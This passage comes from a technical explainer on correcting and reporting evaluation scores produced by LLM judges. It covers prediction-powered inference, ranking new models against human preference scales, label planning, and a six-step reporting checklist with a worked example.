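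If the buyer knew p and q exactly, the margin would be 1.6 points and the system would pass. Feng and colleagues call this difference the oracle gap, and they found it with every practical method they tried, including PPI. PPI approved more good systems than their own test did, but their test shows the buyer how often the judge makes each kind of mistake.

### Comparing and ranking systems

PPI with separate labels for each system removes the bias that can reverse a ranking, but the estimates may still be too uncertain to show which system is better. In the previous section's example, the second system got a lower raw score than the first, although its true score was 84% and the first system's was 80%. With 100 labels per system, the expected difference after tuned PPI would be the true four points, with an interval of about ±9 points. Narrowing the interval to ±4 points would take more than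 500 labels per system. Grading both systems on the same items reduces the number of labels needed if the systems tend to fail on the same items.

Larger differences are easier to confirm. Divekar used 100 human labels and 8,400 judgements to rank three versions of a commercial search system. The uncorrected judge could not tell the versions apart. A live test with customers confirmed the corrected ranking, and the best version raised daily sales by about 4%. This is encouraging, but a random ranking would match the live test one time in six.

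Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, try to rank a new model before any person has compared it with another. They use older models that both people and judges have compared, and model the probability that a judge prefers model i to model j as:

σ( c · (θᵢ − θⱼ) + h )

θᵢ and θⱼ are the models' scores on the scale of human preferences, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The factor c describes how strongly the judge responds to a real difference, and h is its bias from visible features such as length and formatting. After estimating c and h from the older models, the evaluator can calculate the new model's human score from the judge's comparisons alone.

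On Chatbot Arena, this placed models more accurately than the competing methods that Zhou and colleagues tested. They also proved that more judge comparisons cannot remove the uncertainty in the human scale, because that uncertainty depends on the number of past human votes. The method assumes that, apart from the measured features, the judge treats the new model as it treated the older ones. A new style not captured by those features would bias the result, much as in Fiedler's comparison.

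### Reporting a surrogate-assisted score

Arawjo cites a survey in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics. Arawjo and Fiedler both offer checklists for judged evaluations, and the following procedure covers most of their advice.

1. **Plan the number of labels.** Guess ρ² from earlier work with a similar judge, and calculate how many labels the result will be worth with n/(1 − ρ²(1 − n/T)), where n is the number of expert grades and T is the total number of outputs. If the whole set is small enough for experts to grade, skip the judge.
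2. **Finish the judge's prompt first.** Use separate outputs for choosing its wording and examples. If the evaluator adjusts the prompt after looking at disagreements in the labelled sample, the judge will look more accurate on that sample than it is elsewhere, and the correction will be too small.
3. **Draw the labelled outputs at random.** Collect at least 30 for each system, and use the same items when comparing systems. Outputs that someone picked because they looked interesting will bias the correction. Labels from active testing need weights that account for their unequal chances of selection.
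4. **Check the judge on each system.** Report p, q, J and ρ², with intervals for the error rates and J. If ρ² is below about 0.2, use the expert grades alone or improve the judge and test it on new labels.
5. **Correct the score even if agreement is high.** Tuned PPI with separate labels for each system is the safest general choice. Inversion needs a high J, enough right and wrong answers in the sample, and evidence that the error rates apply to the system under test.
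6. **Publish the details.** Give the judge's exact version, prompt and settings, the way the experts graded, the correction used, and the raw and corrected scores. State which sources of uncertainty the interval covers. For a comparison, give an interval for the difference between the systems, and make a weaker claim if J is low or differs between them.

A report on the running example could read: "The judge accepted 78% of 1,900 outputs. Experts graded another 100, drawn at random, and accepted 83. The judge accepted 75 of those 83 and 5 of the 17 that the experts rejected. Tuned PPI gives an accuracy of 82%, with a 95% interval from 76 to 88%. The squared correlation between the judge's and the experts' grades was 0.33, so this estimate is about as precise as one from 145 expert grades without the judge."
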